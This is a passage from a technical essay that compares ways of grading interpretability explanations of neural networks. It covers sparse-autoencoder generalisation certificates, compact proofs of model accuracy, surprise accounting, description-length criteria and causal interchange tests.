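Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so Δ is 17.0 bits. A larger α would shrink this range, and therefore the allowance for sampling error, but would raise the model's measured loss. Smoothing leaves the uniform guesser's loss unchanged, so the threshold for a non-vacuous certificate is also 17.0 bits.

Write M for the original model and M_S for the patched one. The reconstruction-loss gap is the average absolute difference between their losses:

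ε = E| ℓ(M) − ℓ(M_S) |

On any input, the loss of M is at most the loss of M_S plus the difference between the two. Averaging over inputs gives

R(M) ≤ R(M_S) + ε

Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement bound has the same form, with a surrogate in place of M_S and the disagreement rate in place of ε. Patching may improve the predictions on some inputs, and without the absolute value these gains would offset losses on others. The gap depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so ε does not change if patching moves probability from one wrong token to another.

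The next step limits the patched model to features seen in advance. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run 2.24 million tokens of calibration text through the model and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 largest. These P features form the pool G. M_G is the patched model with all other features switched off. The support mismatch η is the probability that a new input activates a feature outside the pool, meaning that M_S would use a feature that M_G lacks. On all other inputs the two models compute exactly the same thing. On the mismatched ones their losses can differ by at most Δ, so

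R(M_S) ≤ R(M_G) + Δη

Putting the two inequalities together gives

R(M) ≤ R(M_G) + ε + Δη

This holds for the population, where nobody can measure any of the three quantities on the right. The certificate estimates them from N new sequences and adds an allowance for sampling error to each. It uses Hoeffding's inequality three times, each time with a third of the permitted failure probability δ. Theorem 1 of the June paper then says that with probability at least 1 − δ

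R(M) ≤ R̂(M_G) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + Δ·( 2√( ln(3/δ) / 2N ) + √( ln(6/δ) / 2N ) )

The hats mark averages over the sample. One of the logarithms contains a 6 because the inequality for the gap allows for errors in both directions.

For Llama, the patched model's measured loss is 6.21 bits, the gap is 0.92 bits, and the 0.29% mismatch adds 0.05 bits, for a total of about 7.2 bits. With 10,000 sequences and 95% confidence, the sampling terms add another 0.7 bits, so the certified limit is 7.9 bits.

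This bound has no penalty for the choice of pool, because the calibration text is separate from the N sequences. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a more conservative version, the exact-P extension, in which the allowance for the patched model's risk holds for all pools of size P at once. There are "m choose P" such pools, so one of the two √( ln(3/δ) / 2N ) terms becomes

√( ( ln(m choose P) + ln(3/δ) ) / 2N )

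The extension is an Occam bound that gives every pool of P features the same code length. Its guarantee on the risk would hold even if someone tried many pools on the evaluation data and kept the one with the lowest risk, but the mismatch term still assumes a pool fixed beforehand. In the experiments the pool was fixed beforehand, so Theorem 1 already applies and the extra penalty is a precaution.

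### Results for three models

The experiments used 32-token sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. The table gives losses in bits per token, and both limits are for 10,000 sequences at 95% confidence.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched layer | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Features in the dictionary (m) | 24,576 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Share of the dictionary in the pool | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
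| Measured loss of the patched model | 7.36 | 6.42 | 6.21 |
| Reconstruction-loss gap | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Certified limit, Theorem 1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Certified limit, exact-P extension | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.7 |
| Loss of a uniform guesser | 15.6 | 18.0 | 17.0 |
| First non-vacuous sample size, exact-P extension | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |

The two limits for Llama are published values, and the limits for GPT-2 and Gemma come from putting measured values into the same formulas. The gaps for GPT-2 and Gemma come from *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), which patched the same layers four months earlier.

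All the limits are well below the loss of a uniform guesser. According to the formula, Theorem 1 needs only about 50 sequences for Gemma, 60 for Llama and 75 for GPT-2 to get below that loss. The thousands of sequences in the last row are due almost entirely to the exact-P penalty.

Oddly, that penalty shrinks as the pool grows past half the dictionary, because there are as many ways to choose P features out of m as there are to choose which m − P to leave out. Llama's pool leaves out only 372 features, so ln(m choose P) is about 2,550, the same as for a pool of 372 features. A pool containing half the dictionary would have a penalty of about 90,800, which with 10,000 sequences would add 36 bits to the bound and make it useless. If every feature is in the pool, the penalty is zero because there is only one possible choice.

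A pool that covers nearly the whole dictionary gets a lower penalty here than one that covers half of it, although we normally think a description is simpler if it needs fewer features. The penalty measures how much freedom there was in choosing the pool, which is what the statistics require, but it is a poor guide to how complicated the representation is.

It also explains the order of the models in the last row. The pools leave out 66 features for GPT-2, 306 for Gemma and 372 for Llama, and the required sample sizes rise in the same order. Without the penalty, GPT-2 would need the most samples instead of the fewest.

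The order also depends on how many features one keeps for each token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeated the exact-P calculation with other settings and found these approximate sample sizes:

| Features kept per token | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 4,000 | 5,008 | 774,261 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 61,383 |
| 64 | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| 128 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,008 |

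Llama needs by far the most data with 16 features and the least with 128. Keeping fewer features makes the reconstruction worse and probably also leaves more of the dictionary out of the pool, which raises the penalty. This is awkward for anyone who wants a readable explanation, because 16 active features are easier to understand than 128 but harder to certify.

Another reason comparisons between the models are unreliable is that the patched layer is in the middle of GPT-2 but almost at the end of Llama, where patching does much less damage than in Llama's earlier layers.

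### The Sparse Semantic Dimension

In February, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal had used nearly the same inequality for a more ambitious purpose. They wanted to explain why large language models work on new text at all when they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. Their answer was that a model's internal activations use a limited vocabulary of features, and that the size of this vocabulary controls generalisation in place of the number of parameters. They measured it with the Sparse Semantic Dimension:

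SSD = P·ln( em/P )

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. The formula is a standard upper bound on ln(m choose P), and the February certificate used it where the June extension uses the exact count.

With this penalty, the certificate became non-vacuous at about 28,000 sequences for Gemma and about 55,000 for GPT-2. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found it striking that Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, was easier to certify than GPT-2, with 124 million. They concluded that larger models learn a more compressible and consistent set of features.

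Going by the formula, the difference between Gemma and GPT-2 may instead come from their dictionary and vocabulary sizes. SSD approximates ln(m choose P) well when the pool is a small part of the dictionary, but very poorly when it covers nearly all of it. As P approaches m, SSD approaches m, while the exact value falls to zero. The February pools covered 98% of Gemma's dictionary and 99% of GPT-2's, so the SSDs were 16,379 and 24,575, almost exactly the dictionary sizes chosen by whoever trained the SAEs (16,384 and 24,576). With a dictionary as small as Gemma's and everything else unchanged, GPT-2 would have needed fewer than 40,000 sequences. Gemma also had an easier target, because its larger vocabulary makes the uniform guesser's loss more than 2 bits higher.

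At 70,000 sequences, the February penalty was 6.5 bits for Gemma and 7.0 for GPT-2. The exact count would have reduced these to about 2.2 and 1.5, which puts GPT-2 ahead, as in the June results. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how one counts pools, and neither ranking is good evidence about which model has more orderly features.

The claim to explain generalisation has a deeper problem, because the February certificate treats the model and the SAE as fixed before anyone draws the evaluation sample. Under that assumption, the number of parameters drops out of any bound, including one from a plain held-out test. The Sparse Semantic Dimension does not remove it, and the penalty accounts only for the choice of pool.

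The guarantee also does not distinguish learning from memorising. As Lotfi and colleagues explain, when the samples are chunks cut from a fixed collection of text, the bound applies to other chunks of the same collection. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal sampled their sequences this way. A model that had memorised all of C4 would have a very low loss on random chunks of it, and could get an excellent certificate if its SAE reconstructed the activations well.

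Lotfi and colleagues needed short codes because they had taken on the harder problem of bounding a model's risk from the data it was trained on. For the GPT-2 Small architecture, their best compressed model had a bound of 12.12 bits, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Rounding and encoding the weights without their special training method gave a bound of 70.76 bits. The compression did a lot of harm, since the certified model had a validation loss of 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary one, and often wrote ungrammatical text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal present leaving the model intact as an advantage of their approach, but a held-out test also leaves it intact.

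The June paper no longer aims to explain generalisation. It uses the inequality to judge the SAE by whether its reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support a bound. Treating the model as fixed is harmless for that purpose.

### Why not bound the model directly?

Anyone who can compute the certificate can also run the original model on the same N sequences and apply Hoeffding's inequality to its loss. The original Llama's measured loss is 5.29 bits. With 10,000 sequences, the inequality adds 0.21, which gives an upper bound of 5.5 bits. Theorem 1 gives 7.9 bits, and the exact-P extension gives 13.7.

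The direct bound will always be tighter than the certificate. On each input, the patched model's loss plus the absolute difference between the two losses is at least as large as the original model's loss, and this still holds for a restricted pool once the mismatch term is included. The measured part of the certificate therefore cannot be lower than the original model's measured loss, and the certificate's sampling terms are also larger. The certificate is looser partly because it double-counts the loss that patching adds. Patching raises Llama's loss from 5.29 to 6.21 bits, and the certificate then adds the 0.92-bit difference to the 6.21.

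Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede the point in both papers. In February, they replied that a direct bound treats the model as a black box, while theirs has separate parts that show whether the problem is a poor patched model, a large gap or too many unfamiliar features. They also hoped that the number of active features could be used to flag unusual inputs while a model is running.

Their June reply, that a direct bound cannot test the SAE, is fair. Such a bound would be the same for an excellent SAE and a useless one, while the certificate gets worse when the SAE damages the predictions. But the reply turns the certificate's limit on the model's risk into a way of grading the SAE, rather than a result wanted for its own sake.

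A simpler way to grade the SAE is by the gap alone, which is how much the loss changes when Llama's activations are replaced. Hoeffding's inequality shows, with 95% confidence, that this change is at most 1.1 bits on average. The full certificate also depends on the model's own loss, so an SAE that does the same damage to two models can pass on one and fail on the other. Suppose patching adds 5 bits to the loss on every input. A model with a loss of 5 bits then has a patched loss of 10, and adding the gap gives 15, which passes because it is below the uniform guesser's 17. A weaker model with a loss of 8 bits has a patched loss of 13, and adding the gap gives 18, which fails.

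Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also asked why one needs an SAE when the same argument could be run on the model's raw neurons. If every neuron is in the pool, they wrote, the penalty vanishes and the result is little more than Hoeffding's inequality. That result is valid but trivial, because it confirms that the model generalises without explaining why. If one keeps only some of the neurons, the predictions may get much worse, because the information is spread across all of them. They expected SAE features to do better, since one could leave out many of them without harming the predictions much.

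Their experiments barely test this, because the pools contained almost every feature, and by their own reasoning a full pool makes the penalty trivial. The experiments therefore amount to a held-out test of the patched model and a measurement of how far it departs from the original. These results are still useful information about an SAE, but they depend little on compression.

### What the authors mean by "faithful"

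Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use "faithful" in a predictive sense that covers only average risk on one distribution of inputs. They offer the certificate as a criterion for when a sparse representation can be used, with caution, as a guide to a model, and say that it is not a complete measure of how good an explanation is.

They also define a trustworthy representation more precisely. It must be useful, meaning that the original model's risk is lower than the uniform guesser's by some margin γ, and faithful, meaning that the risks of the original and patched models differ by no more than some tolerance τ. For Llama with 10,000 sequences, Theorem 1 certifies a margin of about 9 bits, and the measured gap and mismatch put the difference between the original and patched models' risks at about 1 bit, before allowing for sampling error.

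This definition separates usefulness from faithfulness, which the single test conflates. Under it, a non-vacuous bound establishes usefulness, and faithfulness depends on a tolerance that somebody still has to choose. It is also more sensible, because a user can see directly how much the patched model departs from the original. But it weakens the case for using non-vacuity as the test of faithfulness.

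The authors consider an SAE that cheats by copying the activation, which would make its gap zero. They answer that it could still fail, because the mismatch would be high if it needed different features for each new input. This is true, but the mismatch would have to be very high. Ignoring sampling error, with no gap and Llama's loss of 5.29 bits, the limit stays below that of a uniform guesser until about 69% of inputs activate a feature outside the pool. The measured figure is 0.29%.

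A copy that reuses the same features passes even this check. A dictionary with one feature for each raw neuron, and no limit on how many can be active, would reproduce every activation exactly, and all its features would appear in the calibration text, so the gap, the mismatch and the exact-P penalty would all be zero. It would get a better certificate than any SAE in the experiments but explain nothing, since it would only list the activations that the SAE was supposed to make readable. The limit of 64 active features rules out this dictionary, but that limit is chosen before the certificate is computed, and raising it to 128 made certification easier for Gemma and Llama.

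Even a properly sparse SAE may have the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A fairly good reconstruction can therefore be built mostly from the wrong features. The test did not measure a language model's loss, so it does not show that such an SAE would get a good certificate.

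The certificate has no term that would detect this. Shuffling the features at random raises the gap by several bits, but only because it spoils the reconstruction. If two SAEs use different sets of features but produce the same reconstruction for every input, their patched models are identical and have the same losses and gaps. If both pools also cover their whole dictionaries, the certificates are identical too, even if only one SAE's features are the ones the model uses.

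## The view that a better explanation gives a shorter proof or description

Another group of proposals ties the explanation more closely to the model's internals than the sparse-autoencoder certificate does. Someone who understands how a machine works can establish facts about it without trying every setting, and can describe it in fewer words. These proposals therefore judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the model or reduces the number of bits needed to describe the model.

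In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue on philosophical grounds that a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting regularities in them, so a large amount of compression suggests that those regularities are real. They single out compact proofs as a promising way to grade explanations of neural networks.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, which produces a lower bound on a model's accuracy, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes a model's weights and returns a number. They prove once that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. Running the verifier on a particular model completes the proof for that model. The general argument is short compared with the record of the run,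 so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of computation in the run.

Two verifiers can be written without understanding the model. One returns 0 as the lower bound on accuracy for every model, which is always correct but useless. The other runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a huge amount of computation. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a verifier that needs much less computation than the second one and still gives a high lower bound.

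Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, make the explanation a separate input to the verifier V. Writing θ for the weights and π for the explanation, they require

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ), for every θ and every π

The limit has to hold even if the explanation is false, so nobody can improve the score by writing in the explanation that the model is always right. Wu and colleagues measure the faithfulness of π by how close V(θ, π) is to the true accuracy.

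These bounds are proved deductively for every input in the domain, so unlike statistical bounds, they involve no sampling or failure probability δ. A held-out test would be easier, but it doesn't use an explanation, so it can't be used to evaluate one. A deductive proof requires an exact specification of all the inputs and correct answers, which is feasible for arithmetic but not for web text.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

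Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, a component that mixes information from the four positions in proportions that depend on their contents. They trained 151 of these models from different random starts, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation of these models has two steps. First, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so the largest one gets most of the weight. Then it copies what it attended to into the output. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

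There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the brute-force proof runs the model on all of them. The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are only about 87,000 ways to choose these three numbers. For the input 10, 20, 50, 30, the proof checks sequences that end in 30, have 50 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number from the input. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of other numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. So if the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original.

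The subcubic proofs avoid checking even these triples. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets them group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group. Some also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and account for the error this introduces.

| Proof | Approximate cost (arithmetic operations) | Certified accuracy |
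| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without one algebraic refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention and shortcut | 2 million | 28.3% |
| Subcubic, with a cruder approximation of the shortcut | 2 million | 0.0003% |

A model that always answered 63 would be right 6.1% of the time, so only the last limit is vacuous. The proofs that take less computation also leave less of the model unexplained. Gross and colleagues estimate that the number of free parameters left to fill in by observation falls from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the subcubic ones.

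The refinement in the fourth row shows how much a score can depend on the proof writer's skill. Suppose we want the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without checking every triple. We could add the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g, but these may occur at different values of y, so the sum may be too low. If g depends mostly on y, we get a tighter bound by moving its average for each y into f before taking the two minimums. This trick doubles the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation. We need the explanation to know where the trick will help, but someone with the same explanation who didn't think of the trick would get half the score.

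Gross and colleagues also looked for a link between faithfulness and tightness. Some of their proofs treat attention as if it had a single direction, from small numbers to large ones. In the trained models, this direction is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Where the ratio was higher, and the explanation therefore left out less, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter limits. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between models. But on the fitted line, a model one standard deviation above the average ratio gets a limit only about 5 points higher than a model one standard deviation below it. The comparison is also between models that fit one explanation more or less well, not between rival explanations of one model.

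Gross and colleagues point out that the more compact proofs are less faithful to the model's internals, because they save work by replacing parts of the model with something simpler. The brute-force proof uses the model exactly as it is but explains nothing. The single-direction proofs contain a real insight about attention, but they discard components that are small but not zero. The proofs account for the discarded parts by assuming that they do as much damage as they possibly could, which lowers the certified accuracy. Ranking explanations by proof length alone would still favour the cruder ones, so the view needs to use both proof length and certified accuracy, and it has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

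### Rival explanations of one kind of network

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of networks that learn to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations and 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had explained these networks in incompatible ways. One said the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. The other said each neuron sorts the permutations into blocks, called cosets, and treats all members of a block alike.

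Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The neurons use a small set of vectors that the permutations reorder among themselves, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The score of a candidate answer therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which pair the network received. So a single run of an ideal network with this structure shows whether it answers all 14,400 pairs correctly.

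Their verifier first builds the ideal network that the explanation describes and finds the margin between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. It then computes an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal scores. For any input where the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

On 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The limit was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. They had not known this until the proofs failed, and they count the discovery as a success for the method.

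The coset explanation gave a limit of 0% every time, but Wu and colleagues do not conclude that it is false. The neurons in all the networks do sort permutations into blocks. But the explanation omits too much, such as how the neurons combine, and the verifier has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing. A less pessimistic verifier might have proved a tighter limit, since there is no formal rule for turning an informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight limit as strong evidence for an explanation and a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. If the limit defined faithfulness, a true but incomplete explanation would count as completely unfaithful.

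Proofs of this kind have an advantage over the Occam bound, which gave the same score to the two mirrored explanations of the small three-input network. A verifier that compares weights, without running every input, would distinguish them, because the ideal network for the explanation that starts with a and b matches the real network, while the ideal network for the other explanation has to compute an internal value that the real network never computes.

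The same approach can show that someone has described a component without explaining it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers knew that a middle layer of these models doubles the frequency of certain waves, but only because they had run the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues count that as no understanding of the layer at all. They found that the layer approximates an integral:

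∫ ReLU[ cos( k(a + b)/2 + φ ) ] · cos( kc + 2φ ) dφ = (2/3) · cos( k(a + b − c) )

The integral runs over φ from −π to π, k is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, so the sum over neurons approximates the integral. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve can be, so Yip and colleagues could bound it without trying every pair of numbers. They call the bound non-vacuous because it is smaller than the integral.

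### Errors that add up

All these networks have a single layer or something close to it. With more layers, or more approximations in a row, the allowances for error multiply. Gross and colleagues had this problem even within their one-layer model, where attention depends on a product of four matrices. Approximating the product as a whole worked well. When they approximated the factors separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof became useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors fail to build up, in which case no short proof could show that they don't.

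*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce the proofs automatically, since until then people had written one by hand for each model and task. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers at once with one set of features. The proof follows the features from layer to layer. If ε is the error so far, K is the most by which the next layer can magnify a difference, and t is the new error at that layer, then

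next error ≤ K·ε + t

If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 10.2, about a thousand times the error from any one layer. Many of the errors would probably cancel in practice, but a proof can't rely on this without justification.

For a language model with 33 million parameters, the limits were non-vacuous within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. The term t was still useful. It is large when several features act on the same neuron, so it measures what a list of separate features leaves out. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the feature input to a neuron on average. Penalising the overlap in training raised that share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. Other work starts with a smaller problem. For example, *Towards Verifiable Transformers*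 (2026) uses a solver to check claims about individual circuits and does not try to certify a whole language model.

### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, funded the study of the largest-number models. But ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside it in 2024, argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to rule out every unlucky interaction between parts, and proving that there is no hidden structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Nearly everyone expects it, because the digits look random and no one has found a reason why they shouldn't be.

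ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate on the assumption that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and the estimate is revised if more structure turns up. For the largest-number models, such estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they are not guarantees.

ARC grades a heuristic explanation by adding two amounts of surprise, both measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first amount is the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second is the surprise that remains given the explanation. They correspond to proof length and tightness, but they can be added because they are in the same unit.

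ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. Its two halves, with seven gates each, read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
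| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is like a coin toss and takes one bit, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so taking the gate into account reduces each TRUE to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates consists of 15 yes/no coincidences and raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The last pattern adds 7 more coincidences and completes the explanation. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

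The third row uses 15 bits and saves 15.08. By itself, the pattern of NOT gates looks almost worthless, yet the full explanation depends on it. Low scores for partial explanations are therefore weak evidence in this system, as they were for the coset explanation.

Surprise accounting differs from simply counting the bits needed to describe the outputs. "The circuit always outputs TRUE" is a very short description, but it only restates what we wanted to explain. It gets no credit under surprise accounting because it identifies nothing in the circuit that would make TRUE more likely. The method can also favour a dull explanation, since ARC accepts a lookup table if a network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

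A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that the method scores an interpretation we already have but does not show how to find one. In 2024, ARC was still working on algorithms for finding interpretations. It hoped to start from a general explanation with adjustable parameters and train them to minimise the total surprise.

### The shortest description that is also faithful

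Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the minimum description length principle, a standard method for choosing between statistical models. Applied to explanations, it divides the bits needed to convey what a model does into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model from it

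The usual method minimises the combined length of the explanation and the description of its errors, so a shorter explanation can make up for more errors. This makes sense for noisy data, because an explanation should not try to capture the noise. But a neural network is available exactly, so Gauderis and colleagues treat length and errors separately. They look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay below a threshold set by the user.

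The errors must also be the right kind. If only outputs counted, the shortest description of the three-input network would probably be "it outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1". That is correct for every input, but it leaves out the units that compute "or" and "and". Gauderis and colleagues therefore require compositional faithfulness, which means that one can rebuild each component from its explanation:

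distance( component, component rebuilt from its explanation ) ≤ ε, for every component

The odd-number description fails this test because it does not mention the components. An explanation that calls each component "a mathematical function" also fails, because it is short and true but cannot be used to rebuild them. The user also chooses the inputs on which to measure the distance. If these include the results of interventions, the condition covers causal faithfulness as well.

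This framework therefore uses description length to rank explanations that have already passed a separate test, not to define faithfulness. Without that test, leaving out the mechanism would improve an explanation's rank.

Gauderis and colleagues allow the user to restructure a model into simpler parts before explaining it. In the strict version, each original component must correspond to a piece of the new model that does the same thing. They say that in practice one relaxes this condition, requiring only that the overall outputs agree closely. Somebody could then rewrite the three-input network as a device that counts ones, explain every part of that device perfectly, and pass the test with an explanation that is faithful to the rewritten model but wrong about the original. The framework is also theoretical so far, with no experiments on trained networks.

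### Whose language, and which reader?

Any measure of description length depends on the language of the description. One explanation of the small network is very short in a language that has a word for "odd number of ones" and longer in a language that doesn't. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) concludes that no fact about which models are simple holds in every encoding.

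Even researchers who agree on a description language may count different things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they warn that these measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder uses 64 active features from a dictionary of 16,384, and another uses 60 from a dictionary of 131,072. The second uses fewer features but needs more bits to list them, 1,020 compared with 896, because naming a feature takes 17 bits in the larger dictionary and 14 in the smaller one.

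A common defence appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses it to measure both models and explanations. By a classic theorem, changing the programming language changes a function's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all functions. Rao considers this constant negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But explanations that people can read are short, and the constant may well be larger than the difference in complexity between two of them. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning no program can work it out for every function. In practice, researchers have to choose a code and accept the lengths it gives.

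They can at least choose the code in advance, as the Occam bound requires, so that nobody can design it to favour a particular explanation. Proof length also depends on the machine and on what counts as one operation, but it is less sensitive to such choices. No reasonable change would make a proof of 141 trillion operations shorter than one of 34 million.

Rao also proves that an explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must disagree with the model on some input, since otherwise it would be a shorter program for the same function. The comparison is with the shortest program for the function, not the size of the network, so the result does not rule out explaining large networks. The rule "output the largest number" matches a typical model from Gross and colleagues on all but about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A perfect explanation would also have to reproduce those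 13,000 mistakes, which might take far more bits than the rule. Rao shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to be accurate in one region of the inputs.

A short description can also be hard to read. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the length into the bits needed to describe the model's parts and the bits needed to relate those parts to ideas the reader already has. Restructuring a model improves the explanation only if it removes more bits from the first than it adds to the second. If a new set of parts shortens the description of the parts by 1,000 bits but takes 1,500 more bits to interpret, the explanation is worse.

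The second quantity depends on the reader, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives short descriptions to structures people tend to find readable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This works to the extent that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a model that has learned real regularities, a conjecture they take from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. If the conjecture is false, the shortest faithful description may be unreadable.

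### Does simplicity explain why a model works?

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, underlies much of this view. Statistical learning theory appears to support the razor, since shorter codes give tighter bounds, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the theory supports a narrower claim.

The central theorems of statistical learning theory concern the simplicity of a whole class of predictors, meaning how limited the class is in the patterns it can fit. If the class is simple enough, a predictor's performance on the training sample is a reliable guide to its performance on new data. Modern neural networks don't meet this condition, since they can fit even random labels, yet they do well on new images when trained on real labels.

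Many researchers now say that training favours simple networks among all those that fit the data. This claim resembles the classical principle, but it concerns the simplicity of individual models rather than classes of models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual models to good performance on new data in the way the classical theorems do for classes. They think researchers now appeal to simplicity where they used to rely on a theorem.

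Compression bounds apply to individual models and can be non-vacuous, so they look like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds depend on a prior fixed in advance, and are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under that prior. Whether the models are compressible is a fact about the learning problem that the bound does not explain.

A network can have a small Occam penalty without being simple in any ordinary sense. Suppose we choose two networks, each with a billion irregular weights, before seeing any data, and give them the codes 0 and 1. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the penalty for either network is 0.014, which is small because there were only two candidates. Conversely, the class of curves sin(αx) has a single adjustable number, α, but is so flexible that the classical theorems give no guarantee for it.

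If an explanation is short in a code fixed beforehand and agrees with the model on a large sample, the Occam bound guarantees that it will mostly agree on new inputs from the same distribution, whether or not simple explanations tend to be true. Concluding that the explanation probably describes how the model works does require assuming that simple explanations tend to be true, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from trained networks. The permutation networks give a reason for caution, because all 100 performed almost perfectly on the same tidy task but only 55 fitted the tidy explanation.

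## Causal tests define faithfulness, and bounds say how sure we are

Two explanations of the three-input network, one that compares a with b first and one that starts with b and c, had the same agreement rate and the same Occam bound. Setting a single internal value to 0 distinguished them. This suggests that we should define faithfulness by a causal test and use a statistical bound to say how precisely we have measured it with a limited number of such tests.

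### Swapping internal values

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory of the causal part. They treat the network and the explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. An alignment pairs each variable in the explanation with a group of neurons, and translates the neurons' values into values of that variable. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention,

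translation of ( network after the intervention ) = explanation after the matching intervention

The usual causal test is the interchange intervention, often called activation patching. Researchers run the network on a source input and record an internal value, then run it on a base input with the recorded value pasted in. They do the same with the matching variable in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the explanation's.

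In the small network, u records whether a and b differ. In the explanation that starts with b and c, v records whether b and c differ. We align v with u and use a base input where a, b and c are all 0 and a source input where only a is 1. On the source input, u is 1 and v is 0. When we paste these values into the base runs, the network compares 1 with c and outputs 1, while the explanation compares 0 with a and outputs 0.

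There are 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of base and source inputs. The outputs match for 32 of them, so this explanation scores 50%, the same as guessing on a yes/no output. The explanation that starts with a and b matches on all 64.

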